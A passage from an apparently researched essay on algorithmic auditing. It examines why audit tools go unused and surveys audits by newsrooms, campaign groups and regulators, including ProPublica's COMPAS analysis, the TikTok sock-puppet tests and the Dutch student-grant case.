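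Follow-up should last for months after the researchers stop helping. By then the novelty will have worn off, the audited system may have changed, and someone may have had to repair the tool. One-off events such as Twitter's contest can't show what happens over those months, even when they are large. Park and colleagues report that more than 2,000 people attacked chatbots at one such event, held at the DEF CON hacking conference.

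The researchers would also have to count the people who stopped and ask them why. Some will have given up because the tool was confusing or nobody answered their reports, and others will have stopped because they got their answer. A parent who audits a homework app once, finds a serious problem and deletes the app has used the method successfully, although the logs would record them as a lost user.

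The study also needs a comparison group, because some people would test the system without the tool, as Twitter's users did with image cropping. Researchers could offer the tool to a randomly chosen half of the participants and later ask everyone whether they had audited anything by any method. If 5% of people would audit something without the tool and 10% with it, the researchers would need about 435 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 0.05 threshold. They would need more if they assigned whole schools or workplaces, because people in the same school or workplace influence each other. The largest of the tool studies described here had 71 participants.

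A trial of that size is expensive, but teams that already host a public tool could begin with its logs. After excluding their own staff, students and study participants, they could count how many people completed an audit and how many returned a month later to run another.

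## What tool inventories, surveys and interviews say about non-use

There are no long-term trials of audit tools, so most evidence on non-use comes from tool inventories and from surveys and interviews with people who already carry out audits.

### An inventory of 390 tools

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, listed 390 tools and held 27 interviews with 35 people about what they used and what obstacles they faced. The list includes any software, framework or other resource that helps with an audit, such as a checklist. The team compiled it between August 2022 and September 2023, mostly through searches in English.

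The table shows how many tools serve each of seven stages of an audit. It uses the counts in the paper's text, although the paper's own table gives slightly higher ones, such as 194 instead of 184 for standards. Both sets add up to more than 390, probably because some tools serve more than one stage.

| Stage | What the tools help an auditor do | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Learn which systems are in use and what harm they may cause | 43 |
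| Standards | Decide what to judge a system against | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Reach models or data through channels the operator provides | 12 |
| Data collection | Gather evidence outside those channels | 42 |
| Performance analysis | Measure or explain what a system does | 116 |
| Audit communication | Present the results to a wider audience | 2 |
| Advocacy | Campaign for a response | 13 |

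Standards and performance analysis account for 300 of the 412 entries, or 73%. Many of the standards tools are documents rather than something an auditor can run. Seventy-five are statements of principle or similar documents, and only 8% of the standards tools include code or data. An auditor who wants to test a system therefore has far fewer than 390 tools to choose from.

The two communication tools the researchers found both display datasets. They found no registry where auditors, journalists and activists could share audit reports. The low count doesn't prove a shortage, since an auditor can present findings with a word processor. But interviewees wanted more help with the work after testing, especially with bringing together the different professions involved.

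Kun's figure of 435 tools seems to come from a later version of this inventory. The list has grown, but that is not evidence that more people use the tools on it.

### How many auditors use ready-made tools

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people in September and October 2021 for *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022). According to Ojewale and colleagues' summary of the survey, 62% of practitioners used existing tools, but only 7% used a standard framework for the whole audit.

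These percentages describe far fewer than 152 people, because the survey put its questions about auditing methods only to the 56 respondents who had worked on an audit. Not all of them answered every question, and similar questions drew between 43 and 46 answers. The survey reported that 38% used none of the ready-made tools it asked about, and the 62% is the remainder. So at most about 35 people used such a tool, and at most three or four followed a standard framework.

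Even with a random sample of auditors, the 95% confidence interval for the 62% would be about 48% to 76% if 45 people answered. The sample was not random, because the researchers invited people they had identified as active in the field and then shared the survey on social media. The results suggest that ready-made tools were fairly common among auditors in 2021 and standard frameworks were rare, but the exact figures are unreliable.

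The 38% were still doing audits. Most of the auditors said they had built their own frameworks and tools, often for one particular use. Their answers help explain why published tools go unused, but not why a teacher or a union official never audits anything.

### What newer reviews add

*The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 226 tools for developing and managing AI responsibly, a wider category than audit tools. Most were for designers and developers, and few were for end users or the communities a system affects. Only 36.3%, or about 82 tools, came with any sign that their creators had checked whether they were usable or effective. That figure is generous, because a hypothetical case study counted as a check. The review left out tools meant for governments and policymakers, so it can't show how well existing tools serve regulators.

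*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. It found that toolkits and guidelines had become more widely adopted, but practitioners still lacked training, support from their organisations and tools that fitted their daily work.

This is good evidence that some published tools are used. But the review excluded studies that covered only public-sector developers, academics or end users, so it can't show whether adoption has spread beyond companies. It also doesn't measure a rate of use. Its 161 studies relied mainly on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments.

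Surveys sometimes measure approval instead of use. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) asked 128 practitioners to rate 43 requirements for auditing whether a system copes with changed conditions. The practitioners agreed with the requirements in 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings. Agreeing that an audit should record its limitations is easier than recording them, and the researchers note that nobody has yet tested how effective the requirements are in real audits.

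There is even less evidence on whether tools are maintained. Ojewale and colleagues collected activity data for the 98 tools in their inventory that have code on the code-sharing site GitHub. They mainly counted stars, copies and reported issues. A star shows that someone once liked a tool, but not that the tool still works. None of the newer reviews counts how many tools have stopped working.

### People can't find a suitable tool

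Choosing a tool was a major source of uncertainty for the auditors Ojewale and colleagues interviewed. One government auditor described searching for open-source tools and piecing them together, which required enough expertise to know what to look for. Another wanted help choosing tools, not just more tools. Kuehnert and colleagues likewise found it unclear who in an organisation should use which tool, and when.

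The inventory is available as a searchable catalogue, which would help auditors find tools, but several auditors knew about existing tools and still preferred their own. Better search wouldn't change the decisions of two of them. One said that an existing tool would only complicate the work. The other, who worked inside an organisation, said that controlling the testing infrastructure gave auditors power and their verdicts authority.

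These interviews are about choosing between tools. Someone who has never heard of audit tools does not face that choice and is unlikely to appear in a study of auditors.

### The tool needs code or statistics

Some of the best evidence on skills comes from people who don't audit. In *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can*, Cifliku and Heuer (2026) interviewed 21 local journalists in Germany about working with data and AI, and asked how they would investigate local crime using hundreds of police press releases. Several said they would avoid the task because they lacked the training. One struggled to sort information in Excel, and others said they were not data people.

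The journalists then watched videos of two prototypes that collected the press releases, organised them in a spreadsheet and drew maps, without the user writing any code. Many were enthusiastic, which suggests that removing the need to code would help. But they didn't use the prototypes themselves, and the prototypes weren't audit tools. Some worried that checking an AI's output would take as long as doing the work themselves.

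Lack of skill can't fully explain non-use, because the teenagers and students in the usability studies produced credible audits after little or no training. Confidence and the division of labour also matter. A local reporter who has a more skilled colleague may be making a sensible choice by passing a spreadsheet to them.

Removing the need to code also doesn't guarantee that people will understand a method. In tests of an audit-like process made up of interview questions, some non-technical staff struggled to answer.

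### Scrapers break, and nobody maintains them

A journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that their newsroom almost always had to build custom scrapers, and that these "break all the time with all these edge cases". Templates existed, but adapting and maintaining them took a lot of work. The journalist wanted funders to support longer maintenance projects, and suggested giving tools expiry dates so that nobody relied on one that had become inaccurate.

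This fits the nine person-months that researchers spent repeating older TikTok audits. It is a strong explanation for why platform auditing remains specialist work, but it applies to only a small part of the inventory, because only 42 tools collect data and not all of those scrape. Checklists and spreadsheets for paired tests still work when a website changes its layout.

General-purpose software may also last longer than audit software. Auditors often run automated accounts with Selenium, a popular open-source program for controlling a web browser. Software developers also use it to test their own websites, so its survival doesn't depend on auditors, whereas a scraper written for one platform has no users besides auditors.

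### Cleaning the data takes most of the time

A government auditor estimated that 90% of the work was working out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant, whether it made sense to join them, and which measures to calculate. Another auditor said most of the value of data infrastructure lay in cleaning data. Yet Ojewale and colleagues found no tools designed to help auditors manage or process data.

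The 90% is one person's impression, but a share that high would limit how much time an analysis tool could save. Suppose an audit takes 100 hours, 90 of them spent preparing the data. A tool that made the analysis instant would save at most ten hours. If learning the tool took 15 hours, a person who planned only one audit would be better off without it. A tool that halved the preparation time would save 45 hours.

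Preparation takes less time when auditors create the inputs themselves. In a paired test, they already know what every column means because they wrote the CVs. This explanation therefore applies mainly to audits of an operator's records, donated data and documents. The German journalists described similar trouble when public bodies sent many files in inconsistent formats.

### Auditors doubt the method

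Ojewale and colleagues spoke to an auditor at a start-up who wasn't convinced that some methods in popular tools were valid. Another pointed out that a program can vary a system's inputs to produce combinations of details that no real person would have.

The most popular performance-analysis tool the researchers found on GitHub was SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. They cite Kumar and colleagues, who argue that these estimates are easy to misuse and may be unsuitable for judging whether a procedure is just or how someone could get a better decision.

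Another doubt about fairness measures is that they can conflict even when the software calculates them correctly. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 in group A but 20 in group B would repay a loan. A perfect predictor would make no errors in either group, but it would approve 50% of group A and 20% of group B. Approving 35 from each group would equalise the rates, but the lender would have to refuse 15 people in group A who would repay and lend to at least 15 in group B who wouldn't.

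A toolkit can calculate the approval and error rates in both cases, but the auditor still has to make an ethical judgement about which measure suits each case. Reid Blackman, who runs an AI ethics consultancy, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that this is a drawback of ready-made tools.

Careful auditors seem more likely than novices to avoid a tool because they doubt it. SHAP is popular despite the criticism, and Kaur and colleagues found that AI practitioners often trusted model-explanation tools too much and misused them. For non-specialists, trusting a tool too much may be a greater danger than avoiding it, because they may not be able to interpret its results.

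### The tool answers a different question

Studies of fairness toolkits provide the clearest evidence that tools do not match practitioners' needs. These toolkits, such as Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, typically compare a model's outputs or errors across groups. In 2019, Holstein and colleagues found a major gap between the fairness tools researchers offered and what practitioners in companies needed. Later studies of the toolkits found that practitioners also wanted help involving users and subject-matter experts.

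For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies, all of whom had involved users in testing their products. Eight had previously used open-source fairness toolkits. They said the toolkits gave only overall measures, but they needed to know why a particular output had offended someone.

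One practitioner began by measuring bias in language software with a toolkit. Their team then moved to focus groups because it couldn't tell from the numbers why users of certain identities felt uncomfortable. Another practitioner, who worked on recommendations, had to ask users what a suitably diverse set would look like before they could measure anything.

These people did use the toolkits, so their experience is better evidence of limited usefulness than of non-use. The inventory is also evidence of limited usefulness, since it includes 27 tools for measuring fairness and 33 for explaining models, but only two for qualitative analysis. Some auditors told Ojewale and colleagues that they wanted guidance on privacy, transparency and other matters besides fairness. The teachers in Hawai'i who wanted to trace the line of teachers behind a story would also find little in such a toolkit to help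 them.

### What happens when companies ask users to audit

The practitioners in Deng and colleagues' study turned to users partly because their own teams had missed problems. One team had invented fictional customers from different backgrounds, then realised they reflected its own assumptions. Another practitioner brought in native speakers because nobody on the team spoke the language their product translated.

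Involving users created new difficulties. Teams struggled to recruit people with the relevant experience. They also wanted to guide users towards useful tests without passing on their own blind spots. The lesson on bias may have steered the teenagers' audits in a similar way.

Combining the users' answers could hide the problem they were looking for. Suppose 100 people review a chatbot's reply, and five recognise a phrase as an insult to their community. A majority vote would pass the reply by 95 to five, even though those five might be the only reviewers who understood the phrase. The team therefore has to know who objected and why, as well as how many.

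Companies also had reasons to avoid asking. Practitioners mentioned the risk of bad publicity, privacy and legal concerns, and commercial pressures that worked against protecting small groups. Three of the 12 did fairness work outside their official role, and they involved users partly to collect quotations that might persuade colleagues to act. Another practitioner said that users' bad experiences persuaded business managers far better than a data scientist's graphs.

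The researchers looked for practitioners who had tried user audits or were interested in them, so companies that had considered the idea and rejected it are largely missing from the sample.

### The results don't fit a story, a case or a ruling

Audits often report averages, but many of the people who might use them need other information. The Colorado drivers' union, for example, got more use from data on extreme trips than from Uber's average share of fares.

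The German journalists had to find a story in the data that they could defend under their own names. One worried about legal liability for errors in data from outside sources. Others said that the same number could mean different things in different datasets, so an article could be false even if its figures were correct. These concerns would apply to audits too, although Cifliku and Heuer didn't ask about them.

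Lawyers need results that bear on the facts of a case. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports interviews with public defenders about AI tools for their own work. Unsatisfactory results were one of their four main reasons for limited use. The tools found superficially similar cases but often missed the legal issue that mattered. An audit that finds a risk score is biased on average could have a similar weakness, because it may not show that the score harmed a particular defendant.

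A regulator needs a result that it can compare with a rule. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), which concerns audits of software for interpreting DNA evidence, cites earlier work arguing that an audit requirement should describe something an auditor can verify or observe. "The system must be fair" is too vague to meet this standard. A rule could instead require that false-alarm rates for men and women differ by no more than two percentage points, but it would also need to specify the data and the margin of error. An auditor from a campaign group told Ojewale and colleagues that policies were adopting the language of audits without settling what the audits were for.

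But this explanation has clear exceptions. Buolamwini and Gebru's error rates for face classifiers reached Congress and a documentary, and simple tables of outcomes helped establish discrimination by the Dutch tax authority. In both cases the comparison was easy to state and closely matched the accusation. Audits may therefore need a question agreed in advance with the eventual reader more than they need special communication software.

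### Employers restrict the software

The public defenders also named office policies and confidentiality as barriers. They wanted tools that kept their clients' information inside the office. An auditor who sends real case files to an outside model would face the same objection.

German newsrooms had begun to build internal AI systems, partly for data security, and managers had held back some teams. Cifliku and Heuer showed journalists videos instead of asking them to try the prototypes, partly to avoid problems with permission to install software.

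Neither study asked about audit tools, so these are only parallels. The explanation is plausible for newsrooms, schools and public agencies, but it can't account for non-use by people auditing at home on their own devices. It also fits some tools better than others. A paired test in an approved spreadsheet needs no installation, while a browser extension that records a Facebook feed may need approval from several departments.

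### Academic careers reward publication

Researchers often write an audit tool for a paper, and universities may give them little credit for repairing it afterwards. This would explain the dead links and missing code that Mosnar and colleagues found when they tried to repeat the TikTok audits.

The interviews support this only indirectly, because Ojewale and colleagues didn't ask academics whether they had abandoned a tool for the sake of their careers. One auditor did tell them that academia expected more novelty than campaign groups did, and others asked for long-term funding. The researchers recommend that new tools come with a maintenance plan, possibly through a body such as the Linux Foundation, which already hosts several tools.

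Academic careers also can't explain why companies' tools disappear. Large companies built most of the widely used tools for analysing performance, and Meta closed CrowdTangle for its own reasons. A fair test would compare how many tools of the same age and type from universities, companies and non-profits still worked. If the university tools had failed no more often than the others, the explanation would be much weaker.

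### Auditing takes effort and may change nothing

Some people may know about a suitable tool, be able to use it and still decide that an audit isn't worth the effort. The German journalists described data work as time-consuming and said they received no extra pay for it. A reporter with a daily deadline may reasonably choose a quicker story.

The result people expect from an audit also affects whether they carry one out. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 80% of auditors had recommended changes that nobody made. Of the 43 who answered a question about unmet needs, 28 lacked a commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time. Auditors in the survey ranked organisations' unwillingness to undergo an audit and the cost of carrying one out as the top two barriers they faced.

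A company's unwillingness to cooperate is a serious barrier for an auditor who needs a contract, but much less of one for a journalist testing a public website. Legal risk and limited access to data can also hold outsiders back. Campaigners may value an audit even if the company ignores it, because they can use the findings to put pressure on someone else.

### A third-party assessment tested in 2026

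In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid several of these problems by designing a complete process and testing it early. They call it assurance rather than an audit because it examines how a team built a system as well as what the system does, and because it aims to help the team improve.

An outside assessor identifies the people responsible for each part of the system, interviews them, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then grades each stage of the work on a four-point scale from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading" and writes a report with recommendations. The process is meant for experts rather than the non-specialists that many audit tools are supposed to reach.

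Two of the researchers tried it on a large company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second, for one to two hours each. The interviews revealed that staff at the company had built something that, according to its designer, nobody was asking for. At the agency, a person who used the housing system wanted information about its effects on applicants but had no way to get it.

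The same person found the assessor's questions far from their usual way of thinking and doubted that people seeking housing would understand them at all. The researchers conclude that assessors need to adapt the questions for non-technical people, which makes the process depend more on the assessor's skill.

Six experts also gave their opinions after a ten-minute presentation. Most thought experienced professionals could use the process. One couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with accepting an outside assessment, because they thought internal teams knew the business and the system better. Others thought a version for a specific industry might be more acceptable. Participants also raised the cost, the time and the need to keep the process up to date.

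The experts predicted how the process would work rather than reporting that they had used it. In the two trials, the researchers ran the process themselves and collected no data on the systems' performance. Kim and colleagues accept that the evidence is exploratory. It gives good reasons to revise the questions, but nobody outside the team chose to run an assessment, so it does not show uptake.

### The people missing from the evidence

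The main weakness of this evidence is that nearly everyone asked about audit tools was already auditing. Ojewale and colleagues began with professional contacts who had done notable audit work, and only two of their 35 interviewees worked for news organisations. That network would have included few people who had tried a tool once and given up, and nobody who had never heard of the tools.

Surveying only regular auditors could distort both the estimated level of tool use and the ranking of the obstacles. Suppose 1,000 people have a good reason to audit a system. Of these, 800 never hear of a suitable tool, 150 try one and give up, and 50 become regular auditors. If researchers survey only the 50 and find that 31 use ready-made tools, they will report that 62% use them, although the share of the whole group is 3.1%. If all 50 complain about broken scrapers, maintenance will look like the biggest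 obstacle, even though 800 people never heard of a suitable tool.

The existing interviews are therefore a better guide to what would help current auditors than to what would create new ones. Better scrapers and cleaner data would probably save specialists a lot of time, but it is unknown whether they would lead any more teachers or union officials to start auditing.

The studies of German journalists and public defenders partly fill the gap, because neither chose participants for their auditing experience. But the participants were describing other kinds of software. The 2021 survey came closer, reaching 96 people who worked on related matters or were interested in them but had never carried out an audit. Its questions about tools and barriers went only to auditors, so it can't explain why those 96 people had not become auditors.

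## Audits by journalists, campaigners and public bodies

Some newsrooms, campaign groups and public bodies run audits. They have applied published methods, worked with researchers or built their own methods.

### ProPublica and COMPAS

In the best-known audit by journalists, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica tested COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. The reporters studied Broward County, Florida, which used COMPAS scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), they chose the county partly because Florida has strong open-records laws.

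The reporters got scores for 18,610 people from the sheriff's office and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They could then compare the predictions with what happened over the next two years, without access to the software.

The reporters did the analysis themselves but borrowed most of their methods. The matching technique came from a 2010 Florida State University study of COMPAS, and one statistical model came from a study by Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS. For the central comparison, they followed a 2006 paper by Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army, who had used a simple table to compare another risk score's errors by race. Whiteacre had urged correctional facilities to check their own scores this way.

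ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

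Northpointe disputed ProPublica's analysis, according to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*. Either side can cite the table in its support, because a medium or high score was about equally reliable for Black and white defendants, but Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to receive such a score.

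These figures are mathematically linked. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffended, *v* the share of people with a medium or high score who reoffended, and *m* the share of reoffenders with a low score. Then:

False alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If *v* were 61% and *m* were 37% for both groups, the difference in *p* alone would give false alarm rates of about 43% for Black defendants and 26% for white ones. Much of the gap therefore follows from the different arrest rates, which may reflect how police treat each group. Whatever its cause, the gap can still harm people whom judges detain because of wrong predictions.

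ProPublica also estimated that Black defendants were 45% more likely to receive a medium or high score than white defendants of similar age, criminal history and later behaviour. This is weaker evidence, because age was the strongest predictor of the score and ProPublica grouped ages into only three bands. If Black defendants were younger than white defendants within each band, the estimated effect of race would include some of the effect of age.

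Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its two-year data, which made the reoffending rate look too high. The mistake doesn't affect the false alarm rates, because they cover only people who did not reoffend.

Barenstein could find the mistake because ProPublica had published its data. Researchers have used the same data to test many definitions of fairness. *COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a set of lecture notes, presents ProPublica's investigation as a model of reproducible analysis, and Birhane and colleagues credit the investigation with setting the precedent for algorithm audits.

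### The Wall Street Journal's TikTok accounts

In July 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported what TikTok had shown to more than 100 automated accounts, each with its own programmed interests. One account, presented as a 24-year-old from Kentucky, watched videos with tags such as "depression" and "sad" twice and all other videos once. After 224 videos and 36 minutes, 93% of what TikTok showed it was about depression, according to *Auditing TikTok's Recommender System with Sock Puppets* (Aarne, 2022).

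The Online Journalism Awards' finalist page for the project, *Inside TikTok's Dangerously Addictive Algorithm*, reports that two senators cited the Journal's findings, one of them in support of a bill to give users an alternative to personalised feeds. A House subcommittee asked TikTok for information, and eight state attorneys general began an investigation. TikTok challenged the Journal's methods, but said it had changed how people could control the algorithm.

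Other people could not easily check the experiment because the Journal did not publish a detailed account of its tests and results. *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022) called the results interesting but the work "limited in scope and not strictly scientific".

In November 2021, Onni Aarne, a master's student at the University of Helsinki, tried to repeat the depression experiment with Long Play, a Finnish investigative newsroom. A newspaper foundation helped pay for the work. Aarne wrote new software for the accounts, copied the Journal's viewing rule and connected through Atlanta, the closest available location to Kentucky.

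The account's feed included only two videos about depression in almost six hours, the first after about 700 videos. The feeds of two Finnish accounts with no programmed interests included six and four over the same number of videos. Aarne's other accounts were programmed with interests such as politics, school and frisbee golf, and their feeds also showed little or no personalisation.

Aarne concluded that TikTok had probably changed its algorithm in response to the Journal. The timing only partly supports this. TikTok announced in December that it was testing ways to avoid showing people a series of similar videos on topics such as sadness, but Aarne's experiment had ended on 27 November. Some of the changes may already have been in place by then.

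The experiments also differed in ways that could explain part of the result. Aarne's account watched without logging in, because TikTok required an American phone number, which Aarne didn't have. It also ran only once, in a desktop browser. The browser probably isn't the whole explanation, because Mosnar and colleagues later found that watching videos did affect feeds in a browser. AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) mentions another possible explanation. Internal documents that Der Spiegel revealed at about the same time showed that TikTok deliberately withheld some videos it expected users to like.

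Aarne doubted that more variety was a good remedy. It might stop people from finding unusual communities they enjoy, and someone looking for depressing videos could still follow accounts that post them. The Journal's accounts could reveal a pattern, but not which change to the algorithm would leave users better off. Aarne argued that auditors need access to a company's engineers and internal data to work that out.

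### The Dutch student-grant case

In the Netherlands, an audit of a much simpler system led to an apology and compensation. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the agency that administers student grants, checked whether students who claimed a grant for living away from home had moved out. To help staff decide whom to investigate, a rule scored students on three factors, giving higher scores to those who were in vocational education, were younger or lived nearer their parents. The scores ran from 0 to 180, and 60 or more counted as high risk.

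Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, report that the rule contributed to indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background (those who were born outside Europe or had a parent who was), even though it made no reference to ethnicity. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without good enough justification. The discrimination went unnoticed for over ten years, during which DUO scored more than 350,000 students.

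After people raised concerns, DUO asked the national statistics office how many students of each type had such a background. The office supplied counts rounded to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten. Algorithm Audit, a non-profit, used these counts and DUO's own data on the scores in a 2023 audit. In 2024, the education minister apologised on behalf of the government and announced a €61 million compensation plan.

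Algorithm Audit then tested whether another method would have pointed to the same students without any data on migration. Such a method would be useful because privacy law often prevents organisations from recording ethnicity. The team adapted a clustering algorithm that Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya had published in 2021. It works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a measure of unequal treatment. In this case, it was whether the rule rated a student as high risk.
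2. The software sets aside 20% of the records for testing.
3. It puts the remaining students into one group and splits that group in two, keeping students with similar characteristics together.
4. It finds the group in which the measure varies most and splits it again. It stops when another split would make a group too small.
5. It uses the records it set aside to test whether each group's rate differs from everyone else's.

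Holstege and colleagues added the separate test records and a Bonferroni correction to reduce false alarms.

The main analysis covered 214,599 students from 2014. It left out 34,050 students whom the rule couldn't score, for example because their distance from their parents was unknown. The software found three groups.

| Typical members | Students | Rated high risk | Non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
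| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Vocational students, often living near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

These figures suggest that the rule gave a high-risk rating to about 28% of students with a non-European background and 18% of the others. This rough estimate assumes that students in the same group had the same chance of that rating whatever their background.

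The test was easier than a typical audit because the software sorted students by the same three facts that the rule used, so it was bound to recover much of the rule's logic. Anyone who had read the rule could have predicted that vocational students living near their parents would get high scores. The link to migration still came from the statistics office. Holstege and colleagues accept that the tool can't establish unlawful discrimination and recommend it as a starting point for experts.

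The audit also couldn't establish whether the high-risk students were more likely to have made false claims. DUO had manually reviewed only 3,179 students, so the researchers compared the ratings instead of the outcomes.

The minister apologised before the 2025 paper on clustering came out, so the apology is evidence for the value of a simple comparison of groups, not of the new software. Algorithm Audit adopted a published method and funded several academics for six months to improve it. The tool is now free as a Python package and as a web application for people who can't program.

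### Partners and borrowed tools

Campaigners often bring in researchers instead of learning the methods themselves, as Worker Info Exchange and the Colorado drivers' union did for their audits of Uber's pay. Both organisations would therefore need help to repeat the analysis.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes an audit in Missouri that used the professional knowledge of home care nurses. Legal aid organisations and outside researchers were worried about a proposed algorithm for allocating care at home, but they had no realistic data to run through it. The nurses filled in assessments for 1,200 patients, which allowed the coalition to estimate the algorithm's effects before it came into use.

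Journalists have also used other people's software. During the German election campaign of 2021, Mozilla and the data team of the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk examined 366,062 TikTok videos. Mozilla's *Herangehensweisen bei der Untersuchung von TikTok während des Bundestagswahlkampfes* explains that they collected the videos with Junkipedia, an existing tool for gathering social media posts. The Algorithmic Transparency Institute, which runs Junkipedia, took part in the project. Mozilla complained that TikTok offered neither a programming interface nor an advert archive for journalists and civic researchers.

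The largest newsroom projects have usually built their own tools. Birhane and colleagues found that ProPublica and The Markup collected far more data than auditors in other fields, often with custom software. The Markup, for example, studied how Amazon ranked products by training a model to predict where each product would appear. Few local newspapers could afford to work like this.

### What regulators say they need

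Regulators can demand documents and data that a newsroom can't, but they face other difficulties. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together four British regulators, for competition, finance, data protection and communications. For a discussion paper, the forum (2022) interviewed 14 experts and held workshops with academics, campaign groups and companies.

The experts' most basic complaint was that auditors often had no agreed standard to apply. Without one, the forum argued, auditors can offer advice but not assurance. Existing standards tended to state general principles that nobody could test. The experts also worried about the quality of commercial auditors, since anyone could enter the market.

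Outside auditors wanted more access to systems and clearer laws on scraping and test accounts. Several experts said regulators wouldn't have the capacity to investigate every alleged harm, so academics and journalists would remain important. They also complained that too little happened after audits, partly because the people affected had no way to get redress.

Because some companies retrain their models every week or even every day, the forum also suggested limiting how long an audit certificate remains valid.

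The forum distinguishes between three kinds of audit, which can be combined. To examine software that removes hate speech, for example, a regulator could start with a governance audit, checking how the platform defines hate speech and when a person reviews the software's decisions. It could then run an empirical audit, using test accounts to post harmful, harmless and ambiguous messages and recording which ones the software removed. If the results were poor, it could look for the cause with a technical audit of the training data and code.

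The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) lists six methods for such inspections. The institute wrote the report mainly for Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, before Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023.

| Method | What a regulator could learn | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | What the system aims to maximise | The code may be too large for any one engineer to understand, and reveals little about effects |
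| User survey | Which problems deserve investigation | People misremember, and their answers can't establish a cause |
| Scraping audit | What content appears for different searches or groups | Each platform needs its own software, which small page changes can break |
| API audit | Similar information, with less programming | The public interface may not supply the right data |
| Automated accounts | What a particular kind of user might see | The accounts only imitate people |
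| Crowdsourced audit | What real users see | Existing tools had worked only on desktop computers |

The institute derived this list from the work of Sandvig and colleagues and of Bandy, so it offered regulators methods that researchers and journalists had already tried. Legal powers would remove some of the difficulties. For example, a regulator could order a platform to build an interface that supplies the necessary data. But the regulator would still have to hire data scientists and other specialists.

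The institute also warned that these methods aren't enough by themselves, and that inspectors need to read a company's policies and interview its staff as well as measure what its algorithms do. It recommended that regulators be able to penalise platforms that obstruct independent auditors.

### What agencies have run themselves

By 2022, several agencies had already carried out tests of their own. The forum's examples include:

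- The Advertising Standards Authority, which oversees British advertising, created automated accounts to find out whether children received gambling adverts.
- The Competition and Markets Authority used mystery shoppers to study price comparison sites. The market research company GfK wrote the technical report.
- Australia's competition regulator examined the algorithms of Trivago, a hotel comparison site, and found that the ranking favoured hotels that paid Trivago more commission over those with the cheapest rates.
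- In an investigation of Google's shopping service, the European Commission simulated a change in the order of search results to see whether the number of clicks changed.

Most of these tests resemble researchers' methods, but each served a particular case or inquiry. Their use is easier to explain than that of a general-purpose toolkit because the agency already had a question, a legal or policy reason to ask it, and someone waiting for the answer.

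Some public bodies have also built reusable tools. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, made a toolkit for its own AI audits, which it tested in "friendly audits" of organisations, and a separate one for organisations to check themselves. In 2020, the national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK published a shared guide to auditing machine learning in government. The UK's AI Security Institute later adopted an outside tool, Petri, and then helped to develop it.

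A toolkit can make audits more consistent without making them reveal more about how software behaves. Birhane and colleagues describe regulators' audits as mostly procedural, meaning they check whether an organisation has followed the required steps. An organisation could pass such an audit even if its software treated people unequally.

### Which audits changed something

Birhane and colleagues compared academic audits with those by journalists, campaigners, law firms, consultants, companies and governments, and judged that journalism had the most impact. Reporting by ProPublica and The Markup helped bring about a settlement that required Facebook to stop using one of its targeting tools for housing adverts. It also helped end the use of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich, urban patients. The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, won an injunction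 against algorithm-determined cuts to disability benefits in Idaho.

The researchers attribute much of this to how auditors choose and present their work. Successful auditors tended to name a specific system, say what should change, and work with the people affected. Academics concentrated on measurement, and only 14% of the abstracts of their product audits contained the word "accountability".

The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of journalism. Birhane and colleagues searched several years of conference papers for academic work, but for journalism they examined two of the most prominent newsrooms, chosen for their extensive work on AI. A fair comparison would include newsrooms whose audits received no attention.

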